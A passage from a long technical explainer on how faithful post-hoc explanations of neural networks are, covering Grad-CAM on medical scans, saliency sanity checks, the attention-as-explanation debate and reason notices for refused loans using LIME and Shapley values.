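Grad-CAM did far worse in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), where it explained a ResNet that read whole three-dimensional scans. A radiologist who did not know which method had produced each map judged 150 of its heatmaps. Of these, 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The ResNet was the baseline for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to optimize it. These studies used different scans, findings, cut-offs and markings, so they can't establish how well Grad-CAM works in general.

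A heatmap can have a good overlap score and still not convince doctors. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heatmaps from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated with overlap at only 0.46 and 0.43.

### What a match or a mismatch can mean

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the heatmap method causes a badly placed heatmap. A low score for support devices could mean that the network recognised the tube but Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurred its thin outline. It could also mean that the network relied on something else, such as how staff position very ill patients for an X-ray.

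A third possibility is that the network used good evidence that the radiologist had no reason to mark. For example, a radiologist asked to outline a pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse, marks the air. But a large pneumothorax can also push the heart towards the other side of the chest. If a network relied on the heart's position, its heatmap would count as a miss even though that position is a real sign of disease.

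Doctors often treat the same condition by putting a drain in the chest. A network trained on treated patients could learn to detect the drain, which usually lies in or near the air pocket. Its heatmap could then score a hit on almost every treated patient, even though the network would fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) makes the general point that agreement with a radiologist's box cannot show whether a heatmap is related to the prediction.

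The heart is in much the same place on every chest X-ray, so a heatmap that always highlighted the middle of the picture would hit most enlarged hearts without using a network. The hit rate of 0.964 above is hard to interpret without the hit rate of such a fixed heatmap for comparison. The radiologists' markings also have weaknesses. In the widely used collection that *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* examines, a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing the keyword that a program had taken from the written report.

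Agreement with doctors is thus a measure of plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires running the network, for example by covering patches of the image and checking whether the output falls most when the hottest areas of the heatmap are covered. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (2026) measures the two separately. It scored four explanation methods on 2,847 tissue images, once against pathologists' markings and once by how the output changed when pixels were removed or added. Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists on all three networks, but that ranking does not show how the methods did on the other test.

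### Scrambling the network's weights

A heatmap method that ignores what a network has learned cannot explain the network's decisions, even if its heatmaps look sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until all the learned weights were gone, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. In a second experiment, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

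The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards every negative value as it passes back through a ReLU, which gives crisp pictures. Its heatmaps barely changed even after the researchers had scrambled the whole network. Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed a symptom of this in 2016, when guided backpropagation gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph that contained both. Adebayo and colleagues found that its heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

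With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones. The outline remained because the method multiplies a gradient by the input. For example, if three pixels have brightness 0, 1 and 5, and the trained network's gradients are 2, 1 and 1, the products are 0, 1 and 5. If scrambling changes the gradients to −1, 2 and −1, the products become 0, 2 and −5. A heatmap that ignores signs ranks the pixels in the same order both times, because the brightness of the image dominates.

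Later researchers objected to parts of the test. Some comparisons in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* dropped the signs of the attributions. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which integrated gradients passes once the signs are kept. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) attributes the failures to the choice of images. When an image shows a single object, a heatmap may highlight that object whatever the weights are. The study therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed.

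Binder and colleagues also criticised the way the test measures change. One of its measures, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. For two maps of random noise the covariance is close to zero, and so is the index, which the test counts as a complete change. A method that coloured pixels at random would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

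They also argued that scrambling the upper layers should leave some of a faithful heatmap unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no upper layer, trained or random, can use it, and the heatmap should stay cold there. In some designs, such as ResNet, scrambling one layer hardly changes the output because a shortcut connection carries the signal around it. When they measured faithfulness by blurring regions of the image, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation beat the plain gradient, reversing their order in the scrambling test. Binder and four of his five co-authors had helped invent relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the point about noise is simple mathematics.

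These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. They don't fully defend a method whose heatmaps stay the same when the whole network is randomized, because no trained lower layers remain to preserve anything. The results are fairly reassuring for the X-ray study, since Grad-CAM passed the test and also came closest to the radiologists' markings. But passing shows only that its heatmaps depend on the weights, and they could still explain a particular diagnosis poorly.

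### Training a network on expected relevance

If experts can mark where the evidence lies, a developer can also use the marks during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives that class. The last part keeps the weights θ small. In the middle part, A_nd is 1 if a person has marked input d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so this part grows when the network's output is sensitive to marked inputs. Suppose the gradients for three pixels are 0.5, 0.02 and −0.01, and a person has marked the last two as irrelevant. With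 λ₁ = 1000, the middle part is 1000 × (0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.5. The large gradient adds nothing because its pixel is unmarked.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant inputs. When a network's prediction is confident, small changes to the input barely affect it, so the gradient should be small even on relevant inputs.

They tested the method on data with planted shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each training image had a grey square in one corner whose shade gave away the digit. In the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, a network of the same design trained with the penalty reached about 96%, the accuracy this design achieves on normal digits. In another experiment they attached measurements of iris flowers to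 records of breast tumours. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

The method improved behaviour on changed data, though in small experiments where the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves and knew what to mark. In DeGrave's X-rays, someone would first have had to discover that the lettering and the shoulders were shortcuts. Ross and colleagues partly address cases without marks by training one network, marking the inputs with its largest gradients as irrelevant, and training another that has to rely on something else. They repeat this, and an expert chooses among the resulting networks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network avoided the grey squares, but some later ones returned to them.

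The saturated one-input network in the previous case showed that an output can depend on an input and still have a gradient of zero. A network could therefore in principle satisfy the gradient penalty by becoming flat around its training examples and still use the shortcut. The recovered test accuracy is evidence that this did not happen on Decoy MNIST. A heatmap of the same network would be much weaker evidence, because training had pushed the gradients away from the marked areas whether or not the network had stopped using them.

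## Attention weights in a film-review classifier

The heatmaps so far came from methods applied to a finished network. Networks with an attention mechanism compute something similar themselves. They give each word a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the output depends on them. Many researchers coloured the words of a text by these weights and presented the result as the reason for the network's answer. In 2019, two papers disagreed about whether this was justified. One of their test cases was a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

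### How the weights arise

The classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. A recurrent network then processes the embeddings in order, once from left to right and once from right to left. For each word it produces a hidden state h_t, another list of numbers, which combines that word with the words around it. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a score:

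s_t = v · tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q)

Training sets v, W₁ and W₂, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. In question answering, Q represents the question. A review classifier has no question, so it uses learned constants instead. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then computes the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t, and a final layer turns it into the probability that the review is positive.

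Different attention weights can give the same weighted sum. Suppose the review is "Brilliant little film" and, for simplicity, each hidden state is a single number: 2, 0 and 1. "Film" has a state of 1, although the word expresses no opinion, because the recurrent network has carried over information from "brilliant". The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) give 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and the weights (0, 0, 1) also give 1. One heatmap would colour "brilliant" and "little" and the other only "film", but the last layer would receive the same number and output the same probability. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, but it can get as close as needed.

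### Shuffled and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different output. They trained recurrent networks with attention on IMDB film reviews, which average 179 words, and on other classification tasks, such as telling hockey posts from baseball posts and finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. They also trained networks to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

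They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leaving words out. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, while random rankings would agree on half. On the sports posts, τ between attention and gradients was only about 0.1.

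Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients have faults and that the many unimportant words in a long review may add noise to the rankings. But noise doesn't explain attention's weak agreement with the other measures well, because gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention step, τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDB.

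Next they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text. In one negative review, the heatmap highlighted the word "waste", and the network put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. They also used an optimiser to search for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01.

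They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all, like the two sets for "Brilliant little film". The search often found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. Diabetes was an exception, in that different weights did change the output when the network predicted the disease, probably because a few words in the summary are nearly certain signs of it.

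Jain and Wallace concluded that heatmaps of attention weights can mislead, at least for recurrent networks. They acknowledged as a limitation that the attention mechanism might hardly ever produce the substitute weights.

### Is one explanation enough?

This gap is central to the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with gradients but not the experiments with substitute weights. They argued that training adjusts the attention mechanism together with the rest of the network, so overwriting its weights breaks the connection that was supposed to explain the decision. They also argued that an explanation is not false just because another one exists. A film review has 179 attention weights and the classifier outputs one number, so a search that treats every review separately was almost bound to find alternative weights.

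They proposed four tests of their own and compared networks by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

The simplest way to test whether a task needs attention is to train a copy of the network that must give every word the same weight. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but by less than 0.01 on two news tasks. The study dropped the news tasks because attention weights cannot explain much about a network that performs almost as well with equal weights.

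Another test measures how much the weights vary by chance, by training the same network eight times from different random starting points. The weights were fairly stable on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found for such patients were less remarkable than they looked.

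To replace the search through individual texts, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial network on each task. It had to imitate the original network's outputs while producing different attention weights for every text. Its loss was

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ × KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where TVD measures the difference between the two networks' outputs, KL the difference between their weights, and λ how strongly training pushes the weights apart. On film reviews with λ = 0.001, the average divergence reached 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, while F1 was 0.905, no worse than the original. So a single network can classify reviews equally well with almost entirely different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of their results support the claim that the weights are easy to manipulate, though less easy than the separate searches had suggested.

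Their last test uses the weights to guide a simpler model. This model processes each word without its neighbours and combines the words using weights from another source. The table shows its F1 score for each source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The word-level model's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
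| The ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-level model performed better with the ordinary network's weights than with weights it learned itself. Except on anaemia, the adversarial weights were much worse, and on film reviews they were worse than equal weights. This is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights that favour informative words. But it is evidence more about the task than about the network, because the weights helped a different model. The adversarial network classified film reviews well with weights that would mislead a reader, so good performance does not guarantee that the weights show which words mattered.

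Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a decision depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They thought the results should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

### Why so many weights give the same answer

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, traced the problem to the hidden states. Before the final squashing into a probability, the last layer computes W(Σ α_t h_t) + b. The weights add up to 1, so this equals

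Σ α_t (W h_t + b)

Each bracket is the score the classifier would give if all the attention were on one word, and the final score is their weighted average. If the brackets are nearly equal, the weights hardly affect the final score. This often happens in a recurrent network because each state contains information from the whole text. On the SST sentences, a single word's state gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.71, while a neutral word should give about 0.5.

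Their remedy is a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. On film reviews, the penalty lowered F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1 on a scale of 100. Shuffling the weights after training lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 without the penalty, so the output depended much more on which words received the most weight. The 13.4-point drop means that the original weights also mattered. Replacing them with equal weights lowered F1 by 10 points. The drop was only about 2 points in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, where the network trained with equal weights from the start and could adapt to them.

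Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each attention weight by a learned score that depends only on the word. They then deleted the highest-ranked word and counted how often the network changed its decision. Without the learned scores, ranking words by attention weight alone flipped 8.4% of decisions for one type of attention and 5.4% for another. Ranking them by the weight times its gradient raised this to 11.7% and 8.2%, and adding the simplest version of the scores raised it to 14.0% and 11.8%. But ranking by attention weight alone did slightly worse with the scores than without them, so they help mainly when the ranking also uses gradients.

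Another limitation of attention weights is that they are never negative. If a review praises the service but condemns the food and the network rates it negative, both phrases can get large weights, even though the praise counted against that rating. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the part of the input with the largest weight and checked whether the network became less confident, as it should if that part had supported the answer. On Yelp reviews, the network became more confident in 31% of cases. When they multiplied the weights by their gradients, which can be negative, the figure fell to 2%. Standard measures such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test whole groups of highlighted words, did not reveal the problem.

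### Attention trained on human highlights

If attention weights are easy to move, a developer can also move them to where people expect them. Ross and colleagues had used expert marks to penalise gradients on irrelevant inputs. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, instead trained attention weights to match the words that people had highlighted as evidence, by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the mismatch. Their networks judged the relation between two things in a sentence. For example, the relation in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare" is negative, and the evidence is "hurt".

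Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection in which people hold opinions about something, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, in which one thing helps or harms another. To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word with a placeholder and identified the word whose replacement lowered the network's confidence most. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, before reaching that word.

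On GFBF, the training reduced the average number of words a person needed to check from 8.5 to 2.0 when the network was right. Before the training, the weights did worse than chance and often highlighted the object of the relation instead of the verb.

On MPQA, by contrast, plausibility improved but the weights remained unfaithful. Crowd workers found the ordinary weights a sensible explanation 87.9% of the time and the trained weights 93.3%. In direct comparisons, they preferred the trained weights in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary ones in 18.0%, and rated the rest as ties. But finding the most influential word with the trained weights took about 17 checks, worse than chance.

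The workers had judged whether the weights matched the expected relevance, which is what the training had rewarded. The network could still base its answer on other words, since each hidden state also contains information about neighbouring words. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference between the collections comes from the highlights. GFBF highlights averaged fewer than two words, while MPQA highlights averaged more than four and included words such as "over" that a network may not need.

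Developers can also use this freedom to hide what a network relies on. Tutek and Šnajder describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention on chosen words during training while keeping the network's accuracy. A network that exploits a bias in its data could therefore have attention weights that look harmless.

### Many heads and layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention without a recurrent network. Each layer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, that run in parallel. For every position in the text, each head computes weights over the positions it can draw on, and the layer uses the weighted states to build a new state for that position. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 sets of weights for each position. The version of LLaMA-3.2 with about 3 billion parameters has 28 layers of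 24 heads, so it produces 672. Anyone who wants a heatmap has to choose among these sets or combine them.

After the first layer, a position can combine information from several words. Suppose that in layer 1 the position of "film" takes 0.7 of its new state from "brilliant" and 0.3 from itself, while "brilliant" keeps its own state. In layer 2, the position that produces the answer gives 0.9 of its weight to "film" and 0.1 to "brilliant", so a heatmap of that layer shows mostly "film". Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results for each word gives "brilliant" 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 and "film" 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

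The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Abnar and Zuidema's method, which traces attention through the layers, agrees better with gradients and removal tests than raw attention weights do. The method still ignores the transformer's other calculations between attention steps. Liu and colleagues found that nearly all the methods they tested, including ones based on gradients, were less faithful in models with more layers.

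### Tests in language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) adapts the 2019 experiments to language models that generate text, using GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and OPT. The procedure moves attention from some words to others and tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the direction expected from the weights. It first checks that the attention moved, which it did by 16–24%, because unchanged behaviour could otherwise mean that the intervention had failed.

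*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention weights to predict how removing part of the input would change a model's output, and it learns how much to count each head. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head gives two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Removing the first sentence lowers the score of the model's answer by 0.2, and removing the second lowers it by 1.0. Counting the first head 0 times and the second head 2 times predicts both drops. Averaging the heads would wrongly rank the first sentence higher. The paper's method matched the quality of earlier methods that need much more computation.

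*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about pictures. For each region of a picture, it takes the average attention weight from every head (1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads) and uses these to predict the effect of hiding that region. The predictor is trained only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable when the answer is wrong. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, skip the training and score a word by how consistently it receives the highest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay.

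These results are consistent with Jain and Wallace's. Attention weights contain information about which words matter, and a method can extract it, but the evidence that the method is faithful comes from the removal tests.

### Comparison with human gaze

Researchers have also compared attention weights with eye-tracking data, which show how long people look at each word while reading. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) reviews such comparisons for several families of transformers. Some studies used early layers, some the last layer and some all layers, and agreement varied. It also depended on how the model's training task related to the reader's task, though not in a simple way.

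Agreement with gaze, like agreement with highlights, measures plausibility. Gaze is a less precise record than highlights of which words people expect to matter, because people also look longer at long or rare words. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) extends the comparison to people evaluating answers written by language models. These readers look for faults in the text as well as its meaning.

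## Reasons for a refused loan

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused loan applicant to the "principal reasons" for the refusal, such as a short credit history or too much existing debt. Congress added this requirement in 1976, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. If a neural network makes the decision, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation to give these reasons, and the applicant can't query the network or see its weights.

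### What a notice has to get right

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read the law on such notices as a requirement of faithfulness. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, so a believable reason that played no part in the score would break the rule. The lender also may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

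The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons. The interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. In both, the lender names the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The first uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

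Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. It also wanted applicants to learn from the notices where they fell short, so that they could improve their position or correct an error in their records.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, confirmed that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation remain in force. A 2026 rule removed a test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B but did not change the notice requirements.

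### One refusal, four scores

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so anyone can see where an applicant lost points. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose a network takes only an applicant's income and debt as inputs and outputs a refusal score between 0 and 1. The lender replaces one or both of the applicant's values with those of a typical approved customer and records the score each time.

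| The applicant's own values that the network receives | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.5 |
| Debt only | 0.3 |
| Income and debt | 0.9 |

Low income alone raises the score by 0.3 and high debt alone by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.7. The extra 0.3 comes from the combination, and a method that gives each factor one number has to assign it to one of them or split it between them.

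### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only black-box access. LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as words, patches of an image or, here, income and debt. It then makes random versions of the input with some parts missing, queries the network on each, and fits a simple model to the answers. Versions close to the original count more. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

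L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the network, x is the original input, z is a changed version of x, and z′ is a list of 1s and 0s showing which parts of x are present in z. D measures the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω penalises complicated explanations. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models and ruled out any with more than K non-zero weights.

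With only two factors, LIME can use all four versions instead of a random sample. Suppose σ is such that each missing factor halves a version's weight, so the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best linear fit is then

0.067 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × debt

where each factor is 1 if the network receives the applicant's own value and 0 otherwise. LIME would report 0.5 for income and 0.3 for debt. For the actual applicant the formula gives 0.867, slightly less than the true 0.9, because a straight-line formula cannot reproduce the combined effect.

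The result also depends on σ, and the network doesn't determine which σ is right. If all four versions count almost equally, income gets 0.45 and debt 0.25. If versions far from the original count for almost nothing, income gets 0.6 and debt 0.4, the amounts the score falls when the lender replaces each factor alone.

Random sampling also makes LIME's scores vary. Thirty factors have more than a billion combinations, so LIME can try only a few of them. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty from sampling is too large to ignore. A second run could reverse the order of two factors with similar scores, which matters when the notice lists only the top few.

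Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist, although LIME can report how well its formula fits the samples. The parts into which the input is divided may also be unable to express the reason for a decision. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a property of the whole picture, so removing patches would not explain the label.

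### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the factors. The method starts with the approved customer's values, switches them to the applicant's one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in score from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

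If income goes first, it adds 0.3 and debt then adds 0.4. If debt goes first, it adds 0.1 and income then adds 0.6. Income therefore gets (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45 and debt gets (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.7. The general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of factors, S runs over all groups of factors that don't include i, and v(S) is the score when the network receives the applicant's values only for the factors in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

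Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used Shapley values as the basis of an explanation method called SHAP. They considered all explanations that give each feature an amount and add the amounts up, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the amounts add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets nothing.
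- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's amount does not fall.

LIME's formula for the loan broke local accuracy when it gave 0.867 instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it drops the penalty Ω and uses the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where k is the number of factors present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k factors out of M. The weight is infinite when no factor or every factor is present, which forces the formula to pass exactly through 0.2 and 0.9. For two factors the other two versions have equal weight, and the fit gives 0.45 and 0.25 again.

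### What it means to remove a factor

The proof that only Shapley values work takes v(S) as given, but a network needs a value for every input, including those treated as missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways to supply the missing values: insert a fixed reference value, average over values from the whole population (the marginal approach), or average only over people who match the applicant on the known factors (the conditional approach). The marginal and conditional approaches generally agree only if the factors are independent.

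Suppose a network reads only income and outputs 1 for low income and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have low income, and the same applicants have high debt. For an applicant with both, the marginal approach gives income 0.5 and debt 0. Under the conditional approach, high debt implies low income, so knowing the debt alone raises the average score from 0.5 to 1, and income and debt get 0.25 each. A notice that named debt would name a factor the network never used.

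The marginal approach avoids this mistake, but it queries the network about people with low debt and low income, who do not exist in these data. A network's output on such inputs may mean little. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but several of their practical approximations assume that features are independent and so use marginal averages instead.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure called Baseline Shapley in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. It is meant for models that predict the probability of default, and the bank later filed a patent application. The procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that can be named in a notice. It then divides the difference in log odds between the applicant and a fixed, approved reference profile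 among these factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares.

The shares always add up exactly, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that this does not show that the reference or the grouping is right. A large share for revolving credit, for instance, does not show whether the problem is high use of the credit limit, a high balance or a low limit. Adding up separate Shapley values for those three features does not generally give the group's value.

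### An attribution can fit opposite behaviours

Many applicants who read "income too low" will assume that earning slightly more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot, in general, support this kind of conclusion.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP, integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley have both properties.

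Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the refusal score rises with slightly more income" and "it falls". Specificity is the worst-case probability of a right answer when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability when the second is true. For every way of turning the attribution into an answer,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

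Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no use of the attribution does better across the whole class of models.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the applicant but receive the same attribution. Suppose two models read only income, and both output 0.8 for an applicant who earns $30,000 and 0.2 for a reference customer who earns $60,000. In the first, the score falls steadily as income rises. In the second, it climbs to 0.85 at $35,000 and then falls to 0.2. By completeness, income receives an attribution of 0.6 in both models, but a raise of $2,000 would help the applicant under the first and hurt them under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such a model exists for any local behaviour and any attribution value, because the model's behaviour further away can always be chosen to produce that value. Neural networks are flexible enough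 to represent these functions.

The theorem is about attribution methods that are both complete and linear, but two later papers misreport it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands.

It also does not cover every case. Attributions do identify the behaviour of linear models, and the gradient correctly shows the effect of sufficiently small changes. A lender can also restrict the model, for example by requiring that the refusal score never rise with income, a monotonicity constraint of the kind Nair and colleagues discuss. This rules out the model with the bump, so the lender knows without any attribution that a raise cannot increase the score. But the score could still be flat around $30,000 and fall steeply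 at higher incomes. A small raise would then change nothing, and income's attribution would still be 0.6.

The theorem is about the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the real effect with the effect the attribution implied. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images. The tests used only 20 examples per dataset, and the networks for tables were small, but the results suggest that the problem also occurs in practice.

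Their alternative is to test the model directly. A lender that wants to know whether more income would help can raise the income in the application and run the model again. The changed application is a counterfactual input, and using it requires no theory of how to divide credit among features. The test needs many more queries when many features can change together. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, they needed about 20,000 queries to detect whether a model responds to a 5% change in ten features, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real responses found. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. But for one applicant and a handful of factors, changing each factor separately takes very little computing time.

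### Correlated factors

Even a correct explanation of a model's decision may change when the lender retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues give the example of annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. They say SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the other half, although the models differ only in their random seed.

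Two models can make nearly the same decisions and still have different correct attributions. As an invented example, let u be how far an applicant's income falls short and w how far the debt ratio is too high, and suppose the two are nearly always equal. A model that computes 3u + w and one that computes u + 3w then make nearly the same decisions, so the training data do little to determine which is learned. For an applicant with u = w = 1, both give 4, but the first attributes 3 of this to income and the second attributes 3 to debt. Each attribution is correct for its own model.

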